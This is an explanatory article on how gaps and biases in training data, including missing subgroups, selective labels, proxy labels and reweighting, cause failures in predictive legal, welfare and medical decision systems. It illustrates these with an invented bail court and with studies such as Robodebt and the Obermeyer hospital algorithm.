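# Training-data gaps as a cause of failure in deployed legal and decision-support AI systems

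## What is a training-data gap?

Courts, police forces, welfare offices, hospitals and lawyers use AI systems to help them make decisions about people. Many of these systems predict, for example, whether a defendant will come to court, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a benefit claim contains an error. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) lists uses including lending, hiring, pretrial and immigration detention, child-maltreatment screening, public health and welfare eligibility. In these predictive systems, a computer derives the prediction rule from records of past cases, which are called the training data. The deployment population is the people or cases on which an agency then uses the system.

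A training-data gap is a part of the deployment population, or a fact about it, that is missing from the training data or represented there in the wrong proportion. A system with such a gap may pass its developers' tests and still fail in use.

### From past records to a decision

The judges of an invented county court want to know which defendants are likely to miss a hearing, so that they can order those people to report to an officer every week. The city courthouse has files on 10,000 people whom judges released before trial over the past five years. Each file holds the person's age, the charge, the number of earlier missed hearings and a phone number, if the person gave one. It also records whether the person missed a hearing this time, which is the label, or the answer that the model learns to predict. The label is "missed" in 2,000 of the files, so the base rate, the share of cases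 with the outcome in question, is 20 per cent.

The developers randomly set aside 2,000 files as a test set and train the model on the other 8,000. In the simplest kind of model, training means finding weights, which are the points added for each earlier missed hearing or for the lack of a phone number, and subtracted for each year of age. The computer adjusts the weights until the totals separate, as well as they can, the people who missed a hearing from the people who came. It then converts each total into a score between 0 and 100. The court picks a threshold, say 50, and the system flags everyone who scores above it.

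The developers then score the test files, which were not used in training. Of the 400 people who missed a hearing, the system flags 240. Of the 1,600 who came, it flags 160. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags, here 160 out of 1,600, or 10 per cent. It differs from the share of flags that are wrong, which is 160 of the 400 flags, or 40 per cent. The court finds these results acceptable. The next defendant scores 63, a flag appears on the screen, and a judge with a few minutes for the case orders weekly reporting, though the judge was free to decide otherwise.

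### Why the developers' test misses the gap

The county then installs the system in all its courthouses, including one in a mountain district whose old files were kept on paper and never reached the developers. In the city, almost everyone gives the court a phone number, and the few who don't give one often miss hearings. In the mountains, where reception is poor, many people have no mobile phone but still come to court. The model adds the points to their scores anyway. Suppose it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the mountain defendants who would have come.

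The developers had no way to find this out from their test, because the test files came from the same cabinet as the training files. If mountain people make up a fifth of the defendants in the county who attend, the false positive rate for the whole county, in per cent, is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × r

where r is the rate in the mountains. With r at 40, the county's rate is 16 per cent. But the developers measured only the 10, and they would have measured 10 whether r was 0 or 100. Their result fits any county-wide rate from 8 to 28 per cent. A test set ten times as large would pin down the city's figure more precisely and leave that range as wide as before.

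Accuracy on held-out files is a fair guide only if the training cases and the cases in use follow the same distribution. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) points out that real uses often violate this assumption. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and colleagues, 2022) calls the mismatch "population misalignment" and adds that nearly every prediction system has some, if only because the records come from the past and the decisions lie in the future. So a gap alone is little evidence of harm. If mountain people without phones had behaved like city people without phones, r might have been close to 10 and the gap harmless. But the developers cannot tell from their own test whether the court's gap is harmless.

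A training-data gap may also lead developers to pick the wrong model. *Learning under Localized Minority Imbalance* (2026) describes experiments on a dataset deliberately damaged so that the surviving examples of the rarer class no longer represented that class as a whole. Testing models on cases from this same dataset, as developers usually do, could produce scores that were too high. It also favoured models that closely fitted the surviving examples over models that did better on the full population.

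When cases of some kind are scarce but not absent, statisticians can partly correct for the gap by reweighting. If the files had held fifty mountain defendants, the developers could have counted each one several times, so that mountain defendants made up the same share of the data as of the county's cases. They can't do this with no mountain files at all. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026), a study of the datasets researchers use to compare AI models, explains that when a fixed rule always excludes certain cases, no reweighting of the remaining cases can account for them. The developers can then only extrapolate, which here means assuming that the city's rule also works in the mountains. Mitchell and colleagues warn that machine-learning models can do badly under such a shift.

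It is also impossible to tell from the labelled files alone how they were selected. In an experiment described in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers drew samples of AI responses in which those that users had rejected appeared about twice as often as the others, then treated each sample as random. The correlation between selection and outcome was tiny, 0.029 in one setting, yet the resulting error was as large as that of a typical opt-in online survey. More data of the same kind does not fix this. The paper quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." It recommends a probability sample, in which every case has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For the court, that would mean drawing cases at random from all the county's courthouses. A more modest check is external validation, which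 tests the finished model on data from a place or period not used to build it. A few hundred mountain cases would have been enough to reveal a rate of 40 per cent.

### Five kinds of gap

The mountain files are one kind of gap among several, and the differences matter because the repairs differ.

The simplest kind of training-data gap occurs when the data leave out a group of people. For example, a housing office might train a model on applications from its website and then use it to score everyone, including those who apply on paper. The paper applicants are a subgroup, a part of the population that shares a trait, and the training data contain nothing about what predicts need among them. Young people were such a subgroup for a welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam.

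Training data sometimes includes a case but not its outcome. For example, a fire department wants to predict which buildings violate the safety code, but it has results only for the buildings its inspectors chose to visit, so the rest have no label. Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are recorded.

Training data can also lack places or periods. If a tribunal trains a model on rent disputes from 2015 to 2020 and parliament caps rent increases in 2021, the training data reflect a law that no longer applies. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) notes that a tool trained to predict the outcome of lawsuits in some jurisdictions may fail in others, where precedents, procedure and judges' habits differ. For changes over time, it distinguishes data drift from concept drift. If more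 students start to bring rent disputes, but each kind of dispute still ends as it used to, this is data drift. If complaints that used to lose now win, this is concept drift, and the rule the model learned is out of date. Distribution shift is the umbrella term for any difference between the training data and the deployment population that can change how well the model works.

When a variable is missing, the data includes every case but lacks a fact about each one. Suppose a benefits office predicts which claimants will return a form late, but its records do not show whether a claimant can read the language of the form. Two claimants with identical records get the same score, even if one cannot read the form and is far more likely to be late. Collecting ten times as many records would not help, because they would all lack the same variable. Mitchell and colleagues note that one person can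 even score higher than another on one set of variables and lower on a different set.

Finally, the training data may include every type of case but have the wrong proportion of each class, or possible value of the label. Because fraud is rare, a developer might build a training set in which half the claims are fraudulent and half are honest. Suppose a recent change of bank account is four times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones. In the training set, four out of five claims with such a change are fraudulent, so the model gives them a score of 80 per cent. In the office's real caseload, only 2 claims in 100 are fraudulent. The odds of fraud for a claim with a recent change of account are therefore 2 × 4 to 98, or 8 to 98, and the correct score is about 7.5 per cent. If an office notices the problem and knows its true base rate, it can correct the scores by arithmetic,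 which makes this the easiest gap to repair.

A skewed test set can hide a training-data gap. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) reports an example from rain forecasting. The researchers ran the same model on two test sets from the same period in Germany, one sampled evenly and the other overloaded with rain. The model appeared to predict too little rain at every intensity on the overloaded set, but the even sample showed that it predicted too much light rain. A forecaster with only the rainy test set would have adjusted the model in the wrong direction.

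### Two failures with other causes

Two well-known failures look like training-data gaps but are not. One involves a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. There, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

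The algorithm understated Black patients' need for care because it used spending as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. The hospital's records included Black patients, and the labels were accurate. The algorithm also predicted the next year's medical spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients had less access to care, and with the same number of chronic conditions they cost $1,801 a year less on average, so even an accurate forecast of their costs understated their need.

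Obermeyer and colleagues measured the damage in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also used the hospital's data to train new models that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, accurately describe the model that predicted cost as "competently predicting the wrong thing", but they attribute the rise to 46.5 per cent to the change of label, when that figure comes from the simulation. The rise from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent is the better estimate of the effect of changing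 the label alone.

More records of the same kind would have made no difference here, and the hospital already had the diagnoses needed for a better label. The distinction between a poor label and missing data is less clear when nobody has recorded the outcome that matters. Courts have data on arrests but no full record of crimes. A model that predicts arrest therefore has a proxy label, though one could equally say that the true outcome is missing.

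Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019 and had no training data. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints long passages from the official inquiry, describes the procedure. The welfare department compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that a recipient had declared. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the result as the person's income in each. But the law tied benefits to actual income in each fortnight. If someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then received benefits and earned nothing in the second half, averaging would give A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights. The system would assign income to 13 fortnights that had none and might raise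 a debt for them.

The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, and the total cost to the government has passed A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

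People wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, and anyone could have found the fault by reading it. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) argues that the algorithm was so simple that its harms were predictable. The case in hand lacked the person's earnings for each fortnight, and no collection of other people's past cases could have supplied them. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year and, where a discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more specific payment details.

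## When does leaving a group out make the system worse for that group?

In the invented court, the model might wrongly flag 40 per cent of the mountain defendants who would have appeared, or only 10 per cent. The rate depends on how much mountain people's behaviour differs from city people's, and on how many mountain files a model needs to learn the difference. Researchers have expressed this relation as a formula. They have also trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only a group's share of the data. More records of a group often helped that group, but in some cases they made no difference.

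### How a group's error falls as its records grow

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for a model that learns from n records, of which n_g come from group g. Its error on that group is roughly

σ² · n_g^(−p) + τ² · n^(−q) + δ

The group term, σ² · n_g^(−p), is error that only the group's own records can remove. σ² sets its size and p sets how fast it shrinks. If p is 0.5, quadrupling the group's records halves the term. The shared term, τ² · n^(−q), shrinks with each new record from any group, because part of what the model has to learn is the same for everyone. The floor, δ, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. It is high when the recorded facts are poor predictors of the outcome.

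Suppose there are 10,000 records, σ² and τ² are both 1, p and q are both 0.5, and δ is 0.05. If 100 of the records come from the group, the group term is 1/√100, or 0.10, and the shared term is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Adding δ gives an error of 0.16. If 1,000 of the records come from the group, the group term falls to 0.03 and the error to about 0.09. Adding 900 records from outside the group to the original 10,000 would cut the group's error by less than 0.001.

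When σ² is 0.01, the group follows nearly the same pattern as everyone else, and the error is 0.061 with 100 group members and 0.060 with 1,000. The same shortage of records therefore adds less than one error per thousand cases for this group, compared with about seven per hundred for the other.

The formula applies only above some minimum number of records from the group. It can't describe the court's mountain district, which has none, because the group term would be infinite. Only experiments can show what happens when a group is absent.

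Rolf and colleagues work out some simple cases. If developers train a separate model for each group, records from other groups don't help, and τ² is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the outcome and the model correctly ignores it, σ² is zero. In an intermediate case, two groups might share all the weights but have different baselines. The group's own records are then needed to estimate only one number, its baseline, while everyone's records help estimate the weights.

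*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that men and women with similar criminal records may reoffend at different rates, which is why some jurisdictions use gender-specific risk models. Suppose that 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women with a certain record reoffend. If the model has gender as an input, data on 100 women with that record will usually be enough to estimate their rate to within 8 percentage points, and data on 1,000 to within 2.5. If the model lacks that input, it gives everyone the same blended score, which is 38 per cent when women make up a tenth of the files and 30 per cent when they make up half. Adding files on women then moves the score closer to the women's rate and further from the men's, but it is still wrong for both.

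Rolf and colleagues found that adding group membership as an input could also increase the model's errors on a group with very few records, probably because the model had too few cases to learn anything specific to that group.

Developers can also use the formula to divide a fixed budget between groups. Suppose the group makes up a tenth of the population, the developers can afford 10,000 files, and σ² is again 1 for everyone. Overall error is lowest when about 19 per cent of the files come from the group, nearly twice its share of the population. Raising the group's share of the files from 10 to 19 per cent cuts its error from 0.092 to 0.083 and raises everyone else's by less than 0.001, because a group's early records reduce its error more than later ones do.

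### What happened when researchers changed the shares

Face-recognition companies had already reduced their errors on some groups by retraining on broader data. To see how general this was, Rolf and colleagues divided each of five datasets into two groups and varied the groups' shares while keeping the total size fixed. Overall error barely changed across the middle of the range of shares, but the error on each group could change considerably.

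They then fitted the formula to the results, and the constants differed enormously between tasks. One task was to sort pictures of animals and vehicles, the two groups, by whether the thing shown moves by air or by land. According to the fitted formula, increasing the number of animal pictures from 500 to 5,000 would cut the error on animals by about 13 percentage points. Another task was to predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. There, the same increase in the number of women would cut the error on women by about 0.02 of a percentage point.

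These constants are unreliable, as Rolf and colleagues warn. In one experiment, they drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to calculate the best share of one genre in a new set of 40,000. The results ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The formula describes past results reasonably well, but a developer could not safely use it to plan a large data collection.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, ran a broader test on four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, pictures of skin lesions and online comments. They trained models on a random sample, then continued the training on sets of fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. They divided the three real-world datasets in many ways, for instance by the patient's sex, the angle of the X-ray or the subject of the comment. For each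 division they calculated a slope, the gain in accuracy on a group as its share goes from 0 to 100 per cent.

The slopes ranged from 0 (no gain) to 0.14 (a gain of 14 percentage points). The table gives some of the slopes Alloula and colleagues found when they retrained the whole model. The random divisions show how much of a slope can be noise.

| Dataset | Division | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Random | 0.000 |
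| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.009 |
| Chest X-rays | Angle of the X-ray | 0.034 |
| Skin lesions | Random | −0.010 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Collection the picture came from | 0.129 |
| Comments | Random | 0.008 |
| Comments | Whether the comment mentions sexual orientation | 0.094 |

Sex mattered for skin lesions but hardly at all for chest X-rays, so nobody can say in general whether a dataset needs a balance of men and women. The literature is divided even on chest X-rays. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) found that gender imbalance in the data biased the classifiers (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*). Alloula and colleagues cite later studies of medical images in which accuracy on women stayed the same or fell as the share of women in the data rose.

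The flat slopes should be read with some caution, because these models had already been trained on a random sample of everybody before the shares changed. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effect of a group's share on the model's error was about ten times as large as when they retrained only the last layer. A court or welfare office that trains a model only on its own files is also training from scratch, so those results are the better guide to its model.

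### Why rare and badly served groups do not always gain

Alloula and colleagues checked whether groups gained more from a larger share of the training data if they were rare in it, if the model did badly on them, or if one outcome was much more common among them than the other. None of the three traits predicted the gains in all the real-world datasets, though the first two seem like natural reasons to collect more data on a group. Patients with support devices, for example, made up less than a fifth of the X-rays in the initial training data, yet the error on them did not fall as their share rose.

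Some of the traits did predict gains in some datasets. Badly served groups gained more in the X-ray and comment data but not in the skin data, and imbalance between outcomes predicted gains in the comment data. Rarity had no statistically significant link with gains in any of the three datasets. With only 10 to 22 groups per dataset, the tests could have missed a moderate link.

The formula helps explain why the traits are unreliable. Rarity means that n_g is small, but the gain from raising n_g also depends on σ², and a rare group may follow the common pattern. More records help when a model does badly on a group because σ² is large and the records are few, but not when it does badly because δ is high. With imbalance, giving a group with many positive cases a larger share of the training data changes the mix of outcomes, which can move the model's scores towards the right level or away from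 it.

In skin lesion classification, a group's share of the training data seems to explain worse results for women but not for older patients. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained models on seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages. Their basic model did better on men than on women when men made up all or nearly all of the training data, and about equally well when the sexes were balanced. But every mix of ages gave the best results for the youngest patients. The models did worse on older patients even with the mix that favoured them, which had about 1,500 training pictures of patients over 70, compared with about 700 in the mix that favoured the young. Lesions on older skin may be harder to classify. The evidence is only suggestive, since the older mix had half as many pictures in total and Raumanns and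 colleagues ran no significance tests.

### Latent separation

If a group's rarity doesn't tell developers whether its share of the training data matters, the way a model arranges cases internally might. Alloula and colleagues explored this possibility. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers (1,024 in the chest X-ray model), which is a point in what researchers call the latent space. The network's last layer then divides these points into "yes" and "no". If the network puts sick men and sick women in one region and healthy men and women in another, a boundary learned from men alone will also work for women. If it puts sick women somewhere else, it needs women's records to learn where the boundary should go.

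Under the latent separation hypothesis, the further apart a model places two groups with the same label, the more their shares in the training data matter. In the digit experiment, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones, and the digits were red or green. A 3 is odd in either colour, so the model could handle green digits even when its later training included only red ones. But knowing that 7 is odd doesn't help it classify a 2, and accuracy on the digits below 5 dropped sharply as their share of the training data fell. High and low digits were about twice as far apart in the latent space as red and green ones. All these groups had the same size, the same mix of odd and even, and the same initial accuracy, so none of the usual explanations could account for the difference.

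Alloula and colleagues also proved a theorem. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two groups have of falling in any one region of the latent space. The distance is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose it is at most ε between groups with the same label. Take two models that share the same latent space but whose last layers learned from different mixes of the groups. Their accuracies on either group can then differ by at most

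2ε + the difference in their overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by 0.01, no group can gain or lose more than 5 percentage points from the change of mix. A small distance guarantees that the mix hardly matters, but if the distance is large, the mix may or may not matter.

The theorem also covers simple models, in which the inputs themselves take the place of the latent space, but it guarantees little in the court's case. Suppose that, among people who came to court, 3 per cent of those from the city and 50 per cent of those from the mountains gave no phone number. The distance is then at least 0.47, so the theorem does not rule out a difference in accuracy of 94 percentage points.

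The theorem does not apply to models that learn their latent space from the data in question, so the support there is experimental. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, larger distances went with steeper slopes, but the correlations ranged from 0.33, which is weak, to 0.93. They also forced an X-ray model to place the groups closer together. The distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87 and the slope from 0.010 to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79 to 74 per cent, so the model may have become less sensitive to the mix because it had become worse in general.

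The distance is also hard to measure in practice. Measuring it requires records of the group with known outcomes, and the court has none from the mountains. Small samples exaggerate the distance. In the skin data, where the smallest group had 60 pictures, even random halves appeared to be more than 0.25 apart. Alloula and colleagues also measured the distance separately for each number in the list and took the average, which can understate the distance that the theorem requires. Their measure is better suited to ranking groups by how much their shares are likely to matter than to proving that a gap is harmless. The ranking was useful in two large X-ray models built by other teams, where balancing the data by type of X-ray raised accuracy on those groups by about 3 percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little.

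### Records borrowed from elsewhere

The experiments described so far swapped one group's records for another's. In practice, an agency that is short of records on a group usually has to add records from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tried this with intensive-care data from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. For Black patients, the best choice of second hospital raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

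Tan and colleagues then looked for a rule to identify the good hospitals. Choosing hospitals where the group made up a larger share of patients didn't help, nor did choosing those with the most patients from the group. Choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the first hospital's didn't reliably help either. Some of this may be noise. At one hospital, for example, the ethnic group "Other" made up 5 per cent of patients, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and one more wrong prediction would lower the group's accuracy by almost 5 points.

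A better guide was the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. When adding a new hospital's records reduced this difference, accuracy on the group tended to rise. This is partly arithmetic, because if a model flags 30 per cent of a group and only 10 per cent have the outcome, at least 20 per cent of its predictions must be wrong. But the pattern still gives agencies a reason to compare outcome rates before they pool their records.

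Adding records can even harm a model that already has plenty. Rolf and colleagues had 16,965 skin pictures, of which 7,401 came from a single study that contained only benign lesions. They tested the model on pictures from the other studies and measured how often it ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one. It scored 0.890 when trained on all the studies and 0.905 when trained without the large one. This contradicts the formula's shared term, in which every extra record reduces the error.

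Adding other groups' records to the training data may also do little to help or harm a group. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) describes a model trained only on White offenders to predict new arrests. It sorted White offenders into risk classes in about the same proportions as a model trained on everyone. This result covers only the people who stayed in the data, so it doesn't show that the people left out would fare equally well.

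### What reweighting costs

Developers who can't collect more records of a group often reweight the ones they have, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model. In importance weighting, a record's weight is its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the training data. Suppose the court finds 100 mountain files to add to 9,900 city files, and mountain people make up 10 per cent of the county's defendants. Each mountain file gets a weight of 0.10/0.01, or 10, and each city file gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

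The proportions are now right, but the results are less precise, because a tenth of the total weight rests on 100 people. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision. If n₁ files from the group carry a share λ of the weight, and n₀ other files carry the rest, it is

1 / (λ²/n₁ + (1 − λ)²/n₀)

With λ at 0.1, the effective sample is 5,500, so the court's 10,000 files give as much precision as 5,500 would. If mountain people made up 30 per cent of defendants, the effective sample would be only about 1,050.

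Weighting also adds no information about mountain defendants. If three of the 100 had no phone and two of those three happened to miss a hearing, after weighting they count as 30 people without phones, 20 of whom missed a hearing. A thousand real mountain files would have corrected this chance result.

It may therefore be better to weight the files only part of the way towards the group's share of the population. In *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) derived an upper limit on a model's error that consists of a penalty for learning from the wrong proportions and the noise from uneven weights. Full weighting removes the penalty but not the noise, and the best λ lies between the group's share of the files and its share of the population. If the penalty counts three times as heavily as the noise, the court should weight its mountain files up to 7.75 per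 cent instead of 10, which gives an effective sample of about 6,850. If one rule is best for both groups, there is no penalty and the court should leave the weights unchanged. Full weighting becomes the best choice when there are very large numbers of files from both groups.

Partial weighting matched or beat the alternatives in tests on census incomes and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants. Asiaee and Aryan assume that the group's files are typical of the group and that the only problem is how many there are. If the 100 mountain files all came from the one village with good reception, no weighting would help.

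Experiments by Rolf and colleagues also suggest that weighting has only modest benefits. It helped most when a group made up a tiny share of the training set, and it helped less than having a well-proportioned training set from the start. Weighting had little effect on income predictions and increased the error on book ratings.

Some developers instead use weights to make the outcome equally common in every group in the weighted data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effects on a health model. In one set of simulations, a fifth of the people belonged to a group in which 13.5 per cent had the condition, against 10 per cent of everyone else. The overall rate was 10.7 per cent, so each sick member of the smaller group received a weight of 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, which reduced their influence on the model.

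After the weighting, the model missed 36.8 per cent of the smaller group's cases, up from 30.7 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the smaller group's results getting worse. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the change. In these simulations every case was on record. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors screen a group less often and so miss many of its cases, the group's recorded rate may be too low. In that situation, they note, the same weights would raise the group's scores and might correct an error.

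All these methods require someone to decide which groups to weight. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that some choices gave worse results than no correction, and that a visible disparity between two groups is not enough reason to correct for those groups. If the court's model did badly on women only because more of them than men lived in the mountains, giving more weight to women's files would mostly add weight to the files of women in the city.

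## What goes wrong when past decisions hide the outcomes?

The county court's mountain files existed on paper, so a clerk could have typed them in, but some missing outcomes can't be recovered because they never happened. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until the trial, guards bring that person to court, and nobody can know whether the defendant would have appeared voluntarily. The data therefore has labels for how defendants behave when free only for those whom a judge released.

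Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Using bail as an example, they pointed out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of all cases. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) then compared New York judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. The problem affects many courts. According to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, more than 60 per cent of Americans live in places that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions.

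Lenders see repayment only on the loans they approve, just as hospitals see test results only for the patients they test and welfare offices see findings only for the claims they investigate. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working as a student for a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check the company's model against repayment records when it would have refused a loan that the loan officers approved, but not when it would have approved one they refused, because those applicants had no loan to repay. A lender therefore learns which of its loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, and those applicants bear most of the harm from the mistake.

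### How a judge's good decisions mislead a model

Suppose that 1,000 defendants have identical files, with the same age, charge and number of earlier missed hearings. In the courtroom, 800 of them show that they have family support that the files don't mention, such as a parent who promises to drive them to the hearing. The judge releases these 800, and 80 of them miss the hearing. The judge detains the other 200, of whom 80 (40 per cent) would have missed the hearing if released.

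A model trained on the 800 released defendants predicts that 10 per cent of people with this file will miss their hearing. If the court released all 1,000, the rate would be 16 per cent. The lower figure is correct for the people this judge releases, but the court wants to use the model to decide whom to release. If the judge trusts the score and releases the other 200 as well, 80 of them will miss their hearing, while the model predicts only 20.

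The judge's skill causes the error. If the judge had picked the 200 at random, about 16 per cent of the released defendants would have missed their hearing, and the model would have learned the right rate. As with the mountain district, the developers' test can't reveal the problem, because the test files also come only from released defendants.

Judges seem to use facts that never reach the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, a 2022 paper on such hidden facts, describes this as likely both for judges and for borrowers deciding whether to accept a lender's terms. It warns that developers who ignore the hidden facts will get inaccurate predictions and misleading test results.

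Recording family support would not solve the problem by itself. If the judge released everyone who had it and detained everyone who lacked it, the files would contain no outcomes for people without support. Reweighting would not help here, just as it did not help with the missing mountain files. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail with selective labels, even when the record contains everything the decision-maker knew.

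*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions that together would allow an exact evaluation of an algorithm. Among people with the same record, release must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of defendant must have a real chance of release. The judge in the example violates the first condition if the files omit family support, and the second if they record it.

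### Five ways to fill in the missing labels

Anyone who builds a bail model has to decide how to treat the records of detained defendants. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five ways of doing this on 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases from January 2016 to June 2020. About 3.8 per cent of all defendants failed to appear. Among those denied bail, the figure was 0.01 per cent, and these cases typically involved an escape or a death.

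The labels that Steging and Zbiegień chose to distrust included those of people who had not paid their money bail in full, because most of these people stay in jail and 99.3 per cent of the group came to court. This choice matters because people who can't pay make up about a third of those in pretrial detention in the United States. A judge who sets bail has not necessarily concluded that the defendant is likely to miss a hearing, so the hidden outcomes of defendants who can't pay may differ from those of defendants whom a judge refused to release at all.

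The table describes the five methods. The last column shows the rate of missed hearings each would give for the 1,000 defendants with identical files.

| Method | What happens to detained defendants | Assumption | Rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | They keep the label "appeared" | All of them would have come if released | 8% |
| Detention as failure | They get the label "failed to appear" | None of them would have come | 28% |
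| Observed only | Developers leave them out | They are a random sample of all defendants | 10% |
| Observed, reweighted | Developers leave them out and give more weight to released defendants with similar files | Everyone had some chance of release, and the file holds everything that affected the decision | 10% |
| Nearest neighbour | They get a label based on the 52 released defendants with the most similar files | Similar files mean similar behaviour | 8% or 10% |

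The nearest-neighbour result is 8 per cent if the developers copy the most common outcome and 10 per cent if they copy the average. No method gives 16 per cent, because none can recover family support from files that don't mention it.

Keeping the original labels can even make a model treat a risk factor as a sign of low risk. If judges detain almost everyone with a certain charge, almost everyone with that charge comes to court, and the model learns to lower the risk scores of defendants who face it. Treating detention as failure causes the opposite error, because every past detention then counts as evidence of risk, including those that rested on a judge's prejudice.

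Steging and Zbiegień trained three common types of model with each method and scored 18,147 test cases. The predictions depended more on the method than on the type of model. But reweighting gave almost the same predictions as leaving the detained defendants out.

The methods also changed which facts the models relied on. Steging and Zbiegień ranked the facts by importance in one type of model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The leading offence and the type of lawyer were in the top three under every method. Twenty-one facts reached the top 15 under at least one method, but only nine did so under all five.

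All the models predicted poorly. Steging and Zbiegień scored them on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Every combination of model and method scored between 9.8 and 11.5 on cases with a reliable label. Scores on the other cases ranged from 0.2 to 2.8, but they mean little because nobody knows the right answers. For all three types of model, keeping the original labels gave the best scores on those cases, because their test labels were based on the same assumption.

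The study therefore shows that a bail model depends heavily on a guess about detained defendants, but it can't show which guess is best. It also doesn't trace any wrong decision to the guess. Judges usually see bail reports with far more information than this dataset holds, and a model given those reports might depend less on the guess.

A defendant would find it hard to challenge any of these guesses because, as Steging and Zbiegień point out, nobody can prove what they would have done if they had been released.

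De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the consistency of experts' decisions to reduce the problem. If almost every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, developers could treat that agreement as evidence about those defendants' risk. This works only if judges are right when they agree, but they may share a prejudice.

### What strict and lenient judges reveal

Judges differ in how many people they release, and some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges therefore release some people whom a strict judge would have detained, and the data then include a label for what happened after their release.

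The studies of 2017 and 2018 used these differences in a method called contraction. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each hear 1,000 similar cases, and the files now differ enough for a model to rank the defendants by risk. The strict judge releases 800 people, of whom 80 miss their hearing. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 108 do. The researchers take the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 100 the model ranks as riskiest. If 35 of those 100 missed their hearing, the remaining 800 include 73 who did, which is 7 fewer than among the strict judge's 800. The model's choices lead to fewer missed hearings at the same release rate, and every outcome in the comparison is on record.

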